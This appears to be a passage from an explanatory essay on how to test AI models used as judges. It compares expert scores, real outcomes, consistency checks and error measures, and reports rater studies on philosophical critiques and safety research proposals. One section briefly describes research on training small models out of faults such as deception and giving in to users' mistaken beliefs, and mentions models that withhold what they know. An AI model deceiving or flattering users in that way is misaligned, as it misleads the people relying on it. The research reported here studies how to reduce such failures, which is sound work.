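| Who predicted | Accuracy |
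|---|---|
| Best model trained on past journal decisions | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and editorial board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading models without that training | 31.1% |

Gong and colleagues' argument for journal decisions starts from how unreliable reviewers are. One analysis of 48 studies put agreement between peer reviewers at a kappa of only 0.17. But a whole field makes thousands of journal decisions, and Gong and colleagues think that these still contain a consistent signal. The best trained model was Qwen3-4B, a tiny model by current standards. In the other fields, the best models were right between 55.0% and 85.5% of the time.

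The derivation above suggests a less flattering reading of this result, because pooling thousands of decisions removes private noise but keeps shared error. If management journals overrate fashionable theories, a model trained on their decisions will learn to overrate them too, and will score higher on this test for doing so. Gong and colleagues are careful to call the journal's tier an "institutional proxy", not a measure of true quality. The comparison with editors is also uneven. The model had studied 4,479 labelled pitches, while the editors had seen none, and each majority vote came from about three people. The original journals had also seen the methods and results, which the pitches left out. The study is good evidence that a model can learn what a field rewards, but it provides little evidence about whether the field rewards the right things.

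Judges can also be tested against experts who know more than they do. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and extracted the research proposal, without the results, from 1,099 of them. They took their labels from the soundness scores given by reviewers. Those reviewers had read the full paper, so they may have seen the experiments expose a flaw that was easy to overlook in the plan.

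Twelve models labelled these proposals, with a standard prompt and with a strict one that told them to reject anything not clearly strong.

| Average over 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals wrongly approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals correctly approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Average accuracy on the two kinds | 58.9% | 58.2% |

The last row is calculated from the other two, and a judge that guessed would score 50% on it. The strict prompt made the models harsher but hardly improved their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal when given the strict prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with its average accuracy rising from 62.7% to 69.3%.

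The reviewers' extra knowledge also weakens the test. A reviewer may mark a paper down for a problem in the results that nobody could have foreseen, which makes a judge that approved the plan seem too lenient. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers label 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher for each. Models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound, so hindsight isn't the main explanation for the wrong approvals. But the new labels are still expert opinion. Ho and colleagues also kept only papers on which the reviewers had largely agreed, which removes a lot of noise but not the mistakes that all the reviewers made.

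The most direct test of an idea is to carry it out and see whether it works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could do this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* because their experiments took about 30 minutes each. AI agents proposed ways to train small models out of ten faults, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and benchmarks measured whether each method worked. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

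Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, since the agents could revise their methods after each result and the researchers couldn't. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. The set-up is still useful for testing judges, because a judge could predict which of two methods will do better and researchers could check the prediction an hour later. The test wouldn't depend on expert opinion about the ideas, although an AI judge grades the answers in some of the benchmarks.

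### Consistency

A judge's own answers can show that it is wrong even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.3 and gives A and B together a probability of 0.5. The correct probability of A and B together can't exceed that of A, so the judge's two errors must add up to at least 0.2, and at least one of its answers is off by 0.1 or more.

ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, has 18 types of constraint like this one, on probabilities and preferences. Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model answers a set of questions inconsistently, that is a good reason not to trust its reasoning about them. This argument holds even if every expert in the field shares the same error, which is an advantage over expert scores.

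Failing a consistency test reveals an error, but passing one doesn't show that a judge's answers are correct. A model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies both the constraint on A and B and the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. A specialist in 1983 could have held mistaken but perfectly consistent beliefs about stress and ulcers. Consistency tests can catch careless errors, but a judge that applies a mistaken theory throughout may pass them more easily than one that has begun to move away from it.

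ACCoRD also tests a model's beliefs and preferences, which isn't quite the same as testing how it grades. A developer could apply the idea to grading by asking a judge to compare critiques in pairs and checking whether its preferences form a cycle, where it prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Easy versions of these tests soon stop being useful. *LogiConBench* reports that leading models already exceed 95% on existing benchmarks of logical consistency. It instead generates new problems automatically, with chains of reasoning as long as the tester wants. ACCoRD remains useful because the best models still score well below the maximum.

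### Questions with provable answers

Some questions in philosophy have provable answers, and DTBench collects such questions from decision theory. Many of them are variations on Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to take one box or both.

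DTBench has 407 questions with an answer key and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Epoch AI explains that the attitude questions have no objectively correct answers and don't count towards the score. Guessing would get 40% on the questions that count.

The two experts behind the answer key could both have made the same mistake. But when an answer has a proof, anyone who doubts it can check the steps, including a reader who disagrees with both experts about Newcomb's problem. This makes a lasting shared error much less likely than in a rating of how persuasive an argument is.

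This approach is limited because the question philosophers argue about is among the 130 unscored ones and has no answer key. A high score on the other 407 shows that a model understands the problems, which is surely necessary for judging arguments about them. Whether it is enough depends on how far skill at provable questions carries over to the unscored ones, and the answer key can't measure that.

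### How good an outcome has to be

Defenders of expert scores reply that outcomes are proxies too. Citations measure popularity as well as quality, and a journal's tier measures prestige, so these defenders see little reason to replace one flawed standard with another.

An outcome doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, so the reply is weaker than it looks. If the outcome's errors average zero and are unrelated to the judges' errors, they act like private noise in expert scores and add the same amount to every judge's squared distance. With enough items, the most accurate judge will therefore have the smallest distance. For example, suppose the accurate judge and the copying judge from before are tested against an outcome that is typically off by 0.3, three times the size of the experts' shared error. About 300 items would give an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% level, that the accurate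 judge is better. Testing against the scores of twenty experts would have favored the copying judge, and using more items would have made that mistake more likely.

The hard condition to meet is that the errors are unrelated. Reviewers decide what journals publish, and publication in a famous journal attracts citations, so review scores, publication and citations can all favour the same fashionable topics. A language model trained on millions of papers has probably picked up the same preferences. Testing against publication or citations would therefore still favour a judge that copies reviewers. A benchmark result or a laboratory test is a more valuable check because it depends much less on what people think of the idea.

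Delay is a more practical objection. A judge has to be chosen now, and developers will have replaced the model several times by the time citations have accumulated. Testing on old papers avoids the wait, but a newer model's training data may include how those papers turned out. Nori and colleagues held back their 56 most recent cases partly for this reason. Tests also tend not to measure the outcomes people ultimately care about. Microsoft's study measured whether diagnoses were correct, not whether patients got better. Its planned follow-up at a Boston hospital, which has no announced start date, will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians, so expert opinion will be the standard again.

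The defenders' best argument is that outcomes are missing where people most want AI judges. Someone who can run an experiment in 30 minutes has little need for a judge to predict the result. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks. They contrast these with harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, where a flawed human judgment could let an error go unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA because much of the work on reducing risks from AI has no practical empirical test. No later event will settle whether the critique about poverty and freedom deserved 0.35 or 0.78. A developer can test whether a judge of such critiques contradicts itself or misses planted errors, but still has to ask people who know the subject whether it gives the right weight to a good objection.

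## Does the choice of distance change which judge wins?

Suppose experts rate five critiques of one argument 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so one critique is good and four are weak. Three AI judges score the same critiques.

| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Critique 4 | Critique 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flat judge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
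| Lenient judge | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coarse judge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The flat judge can't tell the critiques apart. The lenient judge puts them in exactly the right order but marks them all too high. The coarse judge spots the good critique and gets the small differences between the weak ones backwards. Here is how they do on the common measures, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a pass:

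| Measure | Flat | Lenient | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Mean squared error | 0.092 | 0.130 | 0.008 |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 0.995 | 0.96 |
| Spearman rank correlation | undefined | 1 | 0.11 |
| Exact agreement on pass or fail | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise ranking error | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The flat judge beats the lenient one on both error measures and on exact agreement, although its scores carry no information about the critiques. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns that a judge can have a low absolute error even when it can't tell good work from poor.

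Absolute error counts every tenth of a point equally. Squared error depends mostly on the largest mistakes, so the flat judge's miss on the good critique makes up 0.36 of its 0.46 total. Neither measure shows whether a judge is too harsh or too generous, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also reports signed bias, the judge's average score minus the human average. It is 0.34 for the lenient judge and 0 for the other two.

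Pearson correlation ignores a judge's average and spread, so the lenient judge scores almost perfectly. The flat judge has no correlation because its scores never vary. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks, so a swap between 0.1 and 0.2 can matter as much as a swap between 0.1 and 0.9, and the coarse judge's correlation drops from 0.96 to 0.11. Pairwise ranking error has the same weakness. The experts prefer one critique over the other in eight of the ten pairs. The coarse judge gets four of those eight wrong, and the flat judge ties on all eight, with each tie counting as half an error.

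Exact agreement and kappa depend on the pass mark. If the developer raised the lenient judge's pass mark to 0.7, the judge would agree with the experts on every critique and have a kappa of 1.

### Shrinkage

Squared error and correlation are closely related. Write $\mu_J$ and $\mu_e$ for the average scores of the judge and the experts, $s_J$ and $s_e$ for their standard deviations, and $\rho$ for their correlation. Then

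$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_J - \mu_e)^2 + (s_J - \rho s_e)^2 + (1 - \rho^2)\,s_e^2$$

For the lenient judge, the three terms are about 0.116, 0.0135 and 0.0008. Nearly all of its error comes from leniency, which a developer can remove by subtracting 0.34 from every score. That leaves a squared error of 0.014, far below the flat judge's 0.092.

The middle term rewards shrinkage, which means moving scores towards the middle of the scale. It is zero when $s_J = \rho s_e$, so a judge with a correlation of 0.6 has its lowest squared error when its scores are spread 60% as widely as the experts' scores.

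The effect is easiest to see with yes-or-no reference scores. Suppose a judge picks the right side 80% of the time, and answers $c$ when it leans towards 0 and $1-c$ when it leans towards 1. Its average squared error is

$$0.8c^2 + 0.2(1-c)^2$$

A judge that answers 0 and 1 has an error of 0.20. The error is lowest at $c = 0.2$, where the judge answers 0.2 and 0.8 and its error is 0.16. That is a fifth lower, but the judge still picks the wrong side just as often. A judge that was right only half the time would minimize its error by answering 0.5 to everything.

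Absolute error doesn't reward shrinkage in this case. The average error is $0.8c + 0.2(1-c) = 0.2 + 0.6c$, which is lowest when the judge answers 0 or 1. But a judge that can't tell items apart minimizes absolute error by always giving the experts' median score. On the five critiques, always answering 0.2 gives an absolute error of 0.18, and always answering 0.3 gives 0.24. Squared error reverses the order, at 0.102 and 0.092 respectively.

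Shrinkage helps when readers treat a score as a forecast of what experts would say, because 0.8 is a better forecast than 1 from a judge that is right 80% of the time. It is a problem when a developer wants to know how well a judge tells good work from bad, because two judges with the same ability can get different errors. It also matters if the developer looks for outstanding critiques among scores above 0.9, since a judge that shrinks its scores may never give a score that high.

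Cooper and colleagues found that this problem was serious in LMCA. In September 2025, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall score than a constant guess at the dataset's average, a bit over 0.3. The constant is hard to beat on this measure. A judge with the same average and spread as the experts has a squared error of $2(1-\rho)s_e^2$, and the constant guess has an error of $s_e^2$, so the judge needs a correlation above 0.5 to do better. A lenient judge with the same spread needs a higher correlation. Many of the models that did worse than the constant could still rank critiques much better than chance.

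### Prior expectations and easy items

A judge that can't assess a critique can only guess a typical score. Cooper and colleagues point out that both error measures then mostly reflect that guess. On the five critiques, a judge that always answers 0.3 has a squared error of 0.092, and one that always answers 0.6 has an error of 0.182. The second judge is no worse at assessing critiques, but its guess is too high for these five. Cooper and colleagues don't regard guessing the average well as a skill worth measuring. They suggest adjusting each model's scores to resemble the distribution of human scores before comparing models, at least for some purposes.

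Adjusting the scores wouldn't solve another problem they describe: easy, weak critiques can outweigh the important ones. Suppose a dismissive judge gives the five critiques 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. It scores the weak critiques perfectly but the good one far too low. The coarse judge scores the good one correctly but is off by 0.1 on each weak one. The dismissive judge's mean absolute error is 0.16 and the coarse judge's is 0.08, so the coarse judge rightly wins.

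If we add ten more weak critiques, and each judge treats them as it treated the earlier ones, the dismissive judge's error falls to 0.053 and the coarse judge's rises to 0.093. The dismissive judge now wins because it is better at telling 0.1 from 0.2, a difference that hardly anyone cares about and that may be noise in the experts' scores. Under squared error the dismissive judge also wins, but only once there are more than 64 weak critiques for each good one.

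A dataset of graded work can become a worse test as it grows. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with multiple-choice tests, where adding questions with correct answers can't make the result less informative.

### LMCA's two losses

The 2025 results for LMCA use two losses, which deal with different parts of this problem. The first is the weighted pairwise ranking error. Take two critiques of the same position that the expert scored $r_i$ and $r_j$, with $r_i > r_j$, and let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be the judge's overall scores. The loss on this pair is

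$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i > s_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j) & \text{if } s_i = s_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } s_i < s_j \end{cases}$$

Cooper and colleagues average this over the pairs within each position and then over positions. If the expert gave two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a judge that reverses them loses only 0.02.

Leniency and shrinkage have no effect when the distance uses only the order of the scores. Weighting each pair by the gap between the expert's scores reduces the penalty for misordering critiques that the expert scored almost equally. Those mistakes matter less, and the expert's preference may itself be noise. Comparing only critiques of the same position may also be more reliable than comparing an attack on utilitarianism with an attack on approval voting.

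In the example, the weighting separates the coarse judge from the flat one. Averaged over the eight pairs where the experts have a preference, the loss is 0.05 for the coarse judge, 0.21 for the flat judge and 0.275 for the dismissive judge. Without the weights, the dismissive judge would beat the coarse one, with an error of 0.375 against 0.5.

Weighting doesn't fully solve the problem of easy items, however. The number of pairs of weak critiques grows with the square of the number of weak critiques, so the dismissive judge would win again if one position had more than 22 of them. This hardly matters in LMCA, where the comparison used 856 pairs from 255 positions, or between three and four per position on average.

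The weighted loss depends on the size of the expert's score gaps, so it is not a percentage of mistakes. Random scores lose half the gap on average, so the random loss of 0.173 implies an average gap of about 0.35 between paired critiques. That gap is the maximum possible loss, and GPT-5's loss of 0.080 was about 23% of it, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ranking loss ignores six of the seven scales in LMCA's rubric, and it can't use a position with only one critique. It also can't show whether a judge's 0.9 means the same as an expert's 0.9, which matters to someone who wants to know if a model has written a very strong critique. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a custom weighted loss. Write $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between expert and judge on a scale. When the expert's clarity score is at least 0.5, the loss is

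$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

When the expert's clarity score is below 0.5, it is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}}$$

The loss uses only the product of centrality and strength, since experts often can't separate the two. It has a different rule for unclear critiques because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably say how much of it is correct. For these critiques, the judge's main task is to detect that they are unclear.

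The cut-off means that a small change in the expert's score can change the loss a lot. Suppose a judge gives a critique 0.9 for clarity. If the expert gave 0.51, the loss rises by 0.04, but if the expert gave 0.49, it rises by 0.2. The custom loss also keeps the weaknesses of absolute error, so a judge's loss can still rise or fall because of its prior assumptions about critiques.

### The same models on both losses

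Cooper and colleagues published results on both losses for 28 models. The two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.85, and the same ten models make up the top ten in both.

| Model | Place by weighted ranking error | Place by custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 |
| o3-pro | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-5 nano | 22 | 11 |
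| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 28 | 18 |

GPT-5 was the best judge by either distance. For a developer who could only afford a small model, the choice would have depended on which distance they used. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a clearly lower error than GPT-5 nano when ordering critiques (0.118 against 0.152), but a clearly higher custom loss (0.375 against 0.312).

The most likely explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash gives scores at the wrong level, as the lenient judge does, while GPT-5 nano's scores are near the right level but in a poor order. This is partly a guess, because the losses also cover different scales and different critiques. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite came last on the ranking loss, where it did no better than random scores, but it beat ten models on the custom loss.

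The custom loss is more precise than the ranking loss because it uses 933 critiques. GPT-5's margin of error was about 4% of its custom loss and 20% of its ranking loss. On the ranking loss, GPT-5 and o3-pro were too close to tell which was better.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues wrote that they weren't sure which measure was best. The LMCA score that Epoch AI now republishes uses a Pearson correlation instead of either loss. The correlation compares critiques of different positions and can include positions with a single critique. It still ignores leniency, and a judge that gave every critique half the score it deserved would get a perfect score.

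### Exact agreement and kappa

The large study by Norman and colleagues reports both exact agreement and kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks. On two of the three, the judge with the highest exact agreement differed from the one with the highest kappa.

| Benchmark | Best by exact agreement | Best by kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (85.1%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.51) |
| JudgeBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro (96.4%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (0.88) |
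| RewardBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro (95.6%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.90) |

On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 came sixth by exact agreement and thirteenth by kappa. Such changes in rank can reflect small differences in score. The top seven judges on MT-Bench were within one percentage point of each other on exact agreement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench by about three of its 350 items.

As on MT-Bench, chance correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap between agreement and kappa on JudgeBench. If the two possible answers were equally common, 96.4% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.93, but Gemini's kappa was 0.84. A developer comparing published results should check which items each measure leaves out.

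The choice of benchmark affected the judges' rankings much more than the choice between these two measures. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are objectively correct.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared AI judges with medical experts, and the median agreement across them was 83%. That level of agreement gives a kappa of 0.66 if the judge and the experts each pass half the items, but only 0.06 if they each pass 90%.

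Norman and colleagues met an extreme case in their own study. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A". A judge that picks "A" 95% of the time is right 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. Every judge would get 0, however good it was. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the answer order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

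### Correlation and kappa

Critics of correlation often object that it can't detect a judge that is always too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, uses a two-step test based on this objection. In the study, 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three people scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1.

A judge first had to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 of the 54 did. The second step compared the judge's average kappa with the three people to the people's average kappa with one another, which was 0.80. Judges more than one standard deviation below the human average failed, which left 27.

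Han and colleagues illustrate why the second step is needed with a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 too low. It has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

The objection is right in principle, but the study doesn't show that it matters much in practice. The 27 judges that passed both steps are the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the first pass mark from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same models without using kappa. No judge in the study resembled the hypothetical one, since every model with a correlation of at least 0.85 also had a kappa of at least 0.775.

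This may be because the task leaves little room for leniency. The judges had a correct answer to compare with and had to choose one of three levels for each verdict. Scoring philosophical critiques between 0 and 1 leaves much more room, and the LMCA results suggest that a judge can then match the experts' overall score level without matching their ordering, or the reverse.

### The grading scale

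Developers also choose a judge's scoring scale. Whether models scored out of 5, 10 or 100 wouldn't matter if they simply converted the same opinion into different units. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on all three scales, with fractions allowed on each.

They measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, which also falls when one side scores higher than the other. For the five critiques, the lenient judge would get 0.52 and the flat judge 0. They also report the absolute error as a share of the scale.

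| Scale | Agreement between average human and average model | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 works best overall, but their evidence is weak support for a general rule. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and on the MT-Bench items the order partly reversed, with 0–10 giving the best agreement. The human raters were also less consistent with one another on the 0–10 scale, particularly the six men, whose reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.84, so some of the lower agreement on that scale may come from a noisier reference score.

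The scale hardly affected which judge won. GPT-4o had the highest agreement with the students on all three scales, but on the 0–10 scale Llama 3.3 70B had a lower absolute error, at 0.140 against GPT-4o's 0.141.

The choice of measure had a much bigger effect on which tasks the models seemed good at. These are the results on the 0–5 scale for three of the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Absolute error | Agreement |
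|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.085 | 0.517 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.100 | 0.582 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.102 | 0.905 |

Of the six benchmarks, the models had their lowest absolute error on MT-Bench, but also their worst agreement with people. If most chatbot answers are about equally good, a judge can stay close to the human scores without recognising which answers are better, as the flat judge does. Absolute errors from different datasets are therefore comparable only if the human scores vary by similar amounts.

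### Choosing a distance

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several measures because each one detects a failure that the others miss. Rank correlation matters because people will use the benchmark to rank AI systems. Absolute error reveals a judge that is too strict, and kappa measures agreement on pass/fail decisions. A developer with one use in mind can choose fewer measures.

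If the judge will pick the best of several drafts, only the order within each set matters, so the weighted pairwise ranking error is a good choice. The quality the developer loses by following the judge is an even more direct measure. With the five critiques, the lenient and coarse judges would both pick the best one, so the developer would lose nothing. The flat judge would pick at random, for an average loss of 0.6. The dismissive judge would pick a critique worth 0.2, for a loss of 0.7.

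If the judge will decide what to publish, the developer should measure kappa, precision and recall at the pass mark the product will use. The developer can move the pass mark to suit a lenient judge, subtract a judge's bias or stretch its scores, as long as they work out these adjustments on different items from those used for the final test.

Signed bias is the most relevant measure for reporting a system's average quality, but it needs checking separately on good and bad work. The flat judge has no bias on the five critiques, but its average score would still be 0.3 if a better system wrote five critiques that each deserved 0.9.

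Absolute error suits cases where someone will read the score itself, such as a student who gets a mark. Reporting it next to the error of a constant guess shows whether the judge's scores reflect anything about the individual items. Squared error is better when one large mistake does more harm than several small ones, or when the score is meant as a forecast.

A judge may need to be trained with a different distance from the one used to test it. A small change in a score usually leaves the order of two critiques unchanged, so a ranking error gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the weighted pairwise ranking error only for testing. In training, its model assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and the loss pulls these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's score. A loss on the average digit alone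 would have been simpler, but a model could then match a middling score by splitting its probability evenly between 0 and 9.

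## How consistent are experts, and what does discussion change?

People who grade the same work agree well on some tasks and poorly on others. In Uto's data, two raters of English learners' essays had a weighted kappa of only 0.50, while the researchers who checked formulas for Huang and colleagues reached 0.82 to 0.91. Showing that an AI judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other is therefore a much weaker result for the essays than for the formulas. If two people's scores have a correlation of $r$, the judge's scores may also have a correlation of $r$ with one person's. Under the true-score model, the judge's correlation with a person is its correlation with the true scores multiplied by $\sqrt{r}$. Its correlation with the true scores is therefore $\sqrt{r}$, and it accounts for a share $r$ of the variance in them. That is 90% of the real differences in quality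 when $r$ is 0.9, half when $r$ is 0.5, and only a fifth when $r$ is 0.2.

When people hardly agree with one another, random choices can match theirs about as well as they match each other's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of AI safety research proposals. In a side experiment, researchers chose between human-written and AI-written proposals, and each kind won about half the time. Baig and colleagues think this result is mostly noise, rather than evidence that the AI's proposals were as good as the humans', because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time.

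### The same expert, twice

Few AI benchmarks have experts rate the same item twice, which would help separate an expert's carelessness from lasting differences between experts, but researchers have collected such ratings in other professions. *Noise* (Kahneman and colleagues, 2016) describes pathologists who assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, with a correlation of only 0.61. It also describes software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their estimates differed by 71% on average.

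A correlation of 0.61 between a pathologist's repeated assessments of the same cases is low enough to affect how AI judges should be tested. An AI that exactly predicted the pathologist's average assessment of each case would still have a correlation of only about 0.78 (√0.61) with any single assessment.

The closest thing to a repeat rating in LMCA, the dataset of philosophical critiques, is Emery Cooper's re-check of her own scores as part of a larger test.

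### The LMCA rating test

Cooper and colleagues picked 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's scores at this stage. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, but the others usually did, which may have made them more careful.

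The raters then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and spent more time discussing them in writing. They were supposed to change a score only for reasons related to the critique, not just because others disagreed. The team used the average of the final ratings as the standard and measured everyone's distance from it with LMCA's custom weighted loss.

| Distance from the average final rating | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six rated |
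|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion, closest to furthest | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Raters after discussion, closest to furthest | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The distances in the table favor the human raters, because each rater's own final score is part of the average. If four raters give 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the last rater is 0.2 from the average of all four but 0.27 from the average of the other three. With $m$ raters, a rater's distance from the full average is $1 - 1/m$ times the distance from the others' average, so with four to six raters the distance from the others is 20% to 33% larger. Correcting for this could raise the furthest rater's initial distance from 0.127 to about 0.16. GPT-5's was 0.169, with a margin of error of 0.031, so the test doesn't clearly show that GPT-5 was worse than every human working alone. The humans had also worked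 out the standard together, in meetings without GPT-5.

The gap looks wider on the weighted pairwise ranking error. The raters' initial scores had errors between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. But the margin of error on GPT-5's figure was 0.07, larger than the figure itself, because 19 positions provide few pairs to compare.

Cooper double-checked nearly all her scores before the meetings, and her average distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. After discussion, every rater's distance was between 0.058 and 0.069, so double-checking accounted for at least 70% of Cooper's total improvement, without taking up anyone else's time. She could see the best AI judges' ratings while she checked, but felt that they helped very little compared with looking again.

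Some of that improvement may have other causes. Cooper had rated many of these critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, so part of the change may come from applying the current one. Her final scores, which she developed from the checked ones, also count towards the average. Even so, a careful expert's first score seems to contain a lot of error that the expert can find without help.

This error makes AI judges look worse than they are. If the final average is close to the truth, even a perfect judge would have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings. GPT-5's loss against those ratings was 0.206, so about 60% of it would remain even if GPT-5 made no mistakes. Against the checked ratings, a perfect judge's loss would be 0.079. Cooper and colleagues concluded that they needed more double-checked and double-rated critiques, and harder arguments, to keep this limit on measured performance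 above the best models.

Elsewhere in LMCA, Cooper re-checked the critiques where her scores differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses mistakes the judges shared. If Cooper and the judges both overrated a critique, she would have had no reason to look at it again. Re-checking this way makes some reference scores more accurate, but it also moves the reference scores closer to the judges' scores overall.

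### Why the raters disagreed

Most of the large initial gaps between raters' scores arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Fewer came from disagreement about whether a line of argument was right. Correctness scores often differed only because a rater had roughly estimated the share of a critique's claims that were true and got it wrong, and those gaps were easy to close.

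Raters also had to decide how much background knowledge to bring to an argument. One LMCA position holds that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for some particular person, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that principle intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong at first sight. But philosophers have well-known objections to the principle, and a rater who takes them into account will give a lower score. Cooper and colleagues tried to find a middle ground between judging on first impressions and using specialist knowledge, but didn't always agree on where it should be.

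Between about 0.2 and 0.8 on the scale, raters sometimes found no concrete reason for a gap of less than 0.3. Near the ends, they could usually identify a reason for even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. A judge's small errors on middling critiques are therefore weaker evidence of its ability than errors of the same size on very weak ones.

The meetings narrowed the vast majority of large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters, but three disputes remained. In one, raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. In another, on the critique about poverty and freedom, they differed over how compelling an example was. The third concerned a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. Its objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live,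 which planners should not override.

Oesterheld gave this critique 0.13 overall, Nguyen 0.40, Cooper 0.45 and Kastner 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken the objection into account. Anyone who proposes moving families by force presumably knows that it limits their freedom and thinks the benefits are worth it, in which case the author learns almost nothing new from the critique. On another reading, the proposal never mentions freedom, and the critique points out a serious omission.

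Three lasting disputes in 52 critiques is a good result for philosophy. But four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and people who developed a rubric together probably apply it more consistently than strangers would.

### Discussion in pairs

TASTE tests agreement among people who have not all talked to each other. A proposal's value is also harder to settle by argument, because it depends on how future experiments turn out.

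Baig and colleagues took 93 project proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team selected 45 questions, including some it had written itself. A multi-stage system built on the same model then produced three new proposals for each question, or 135 in all. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1, a typical language model's idea, to 5, an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, they also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.

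Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then formed two pairs. Partners discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores individually. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair. Partners would not improve this measure merely by persuading each other.

The headline result is that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. These figures differ in two ways, however. The 53% covers all ratings before discussion, and the 68% covers only ratings made with strong confidence after it. For proposals answering the same question, the full results were:

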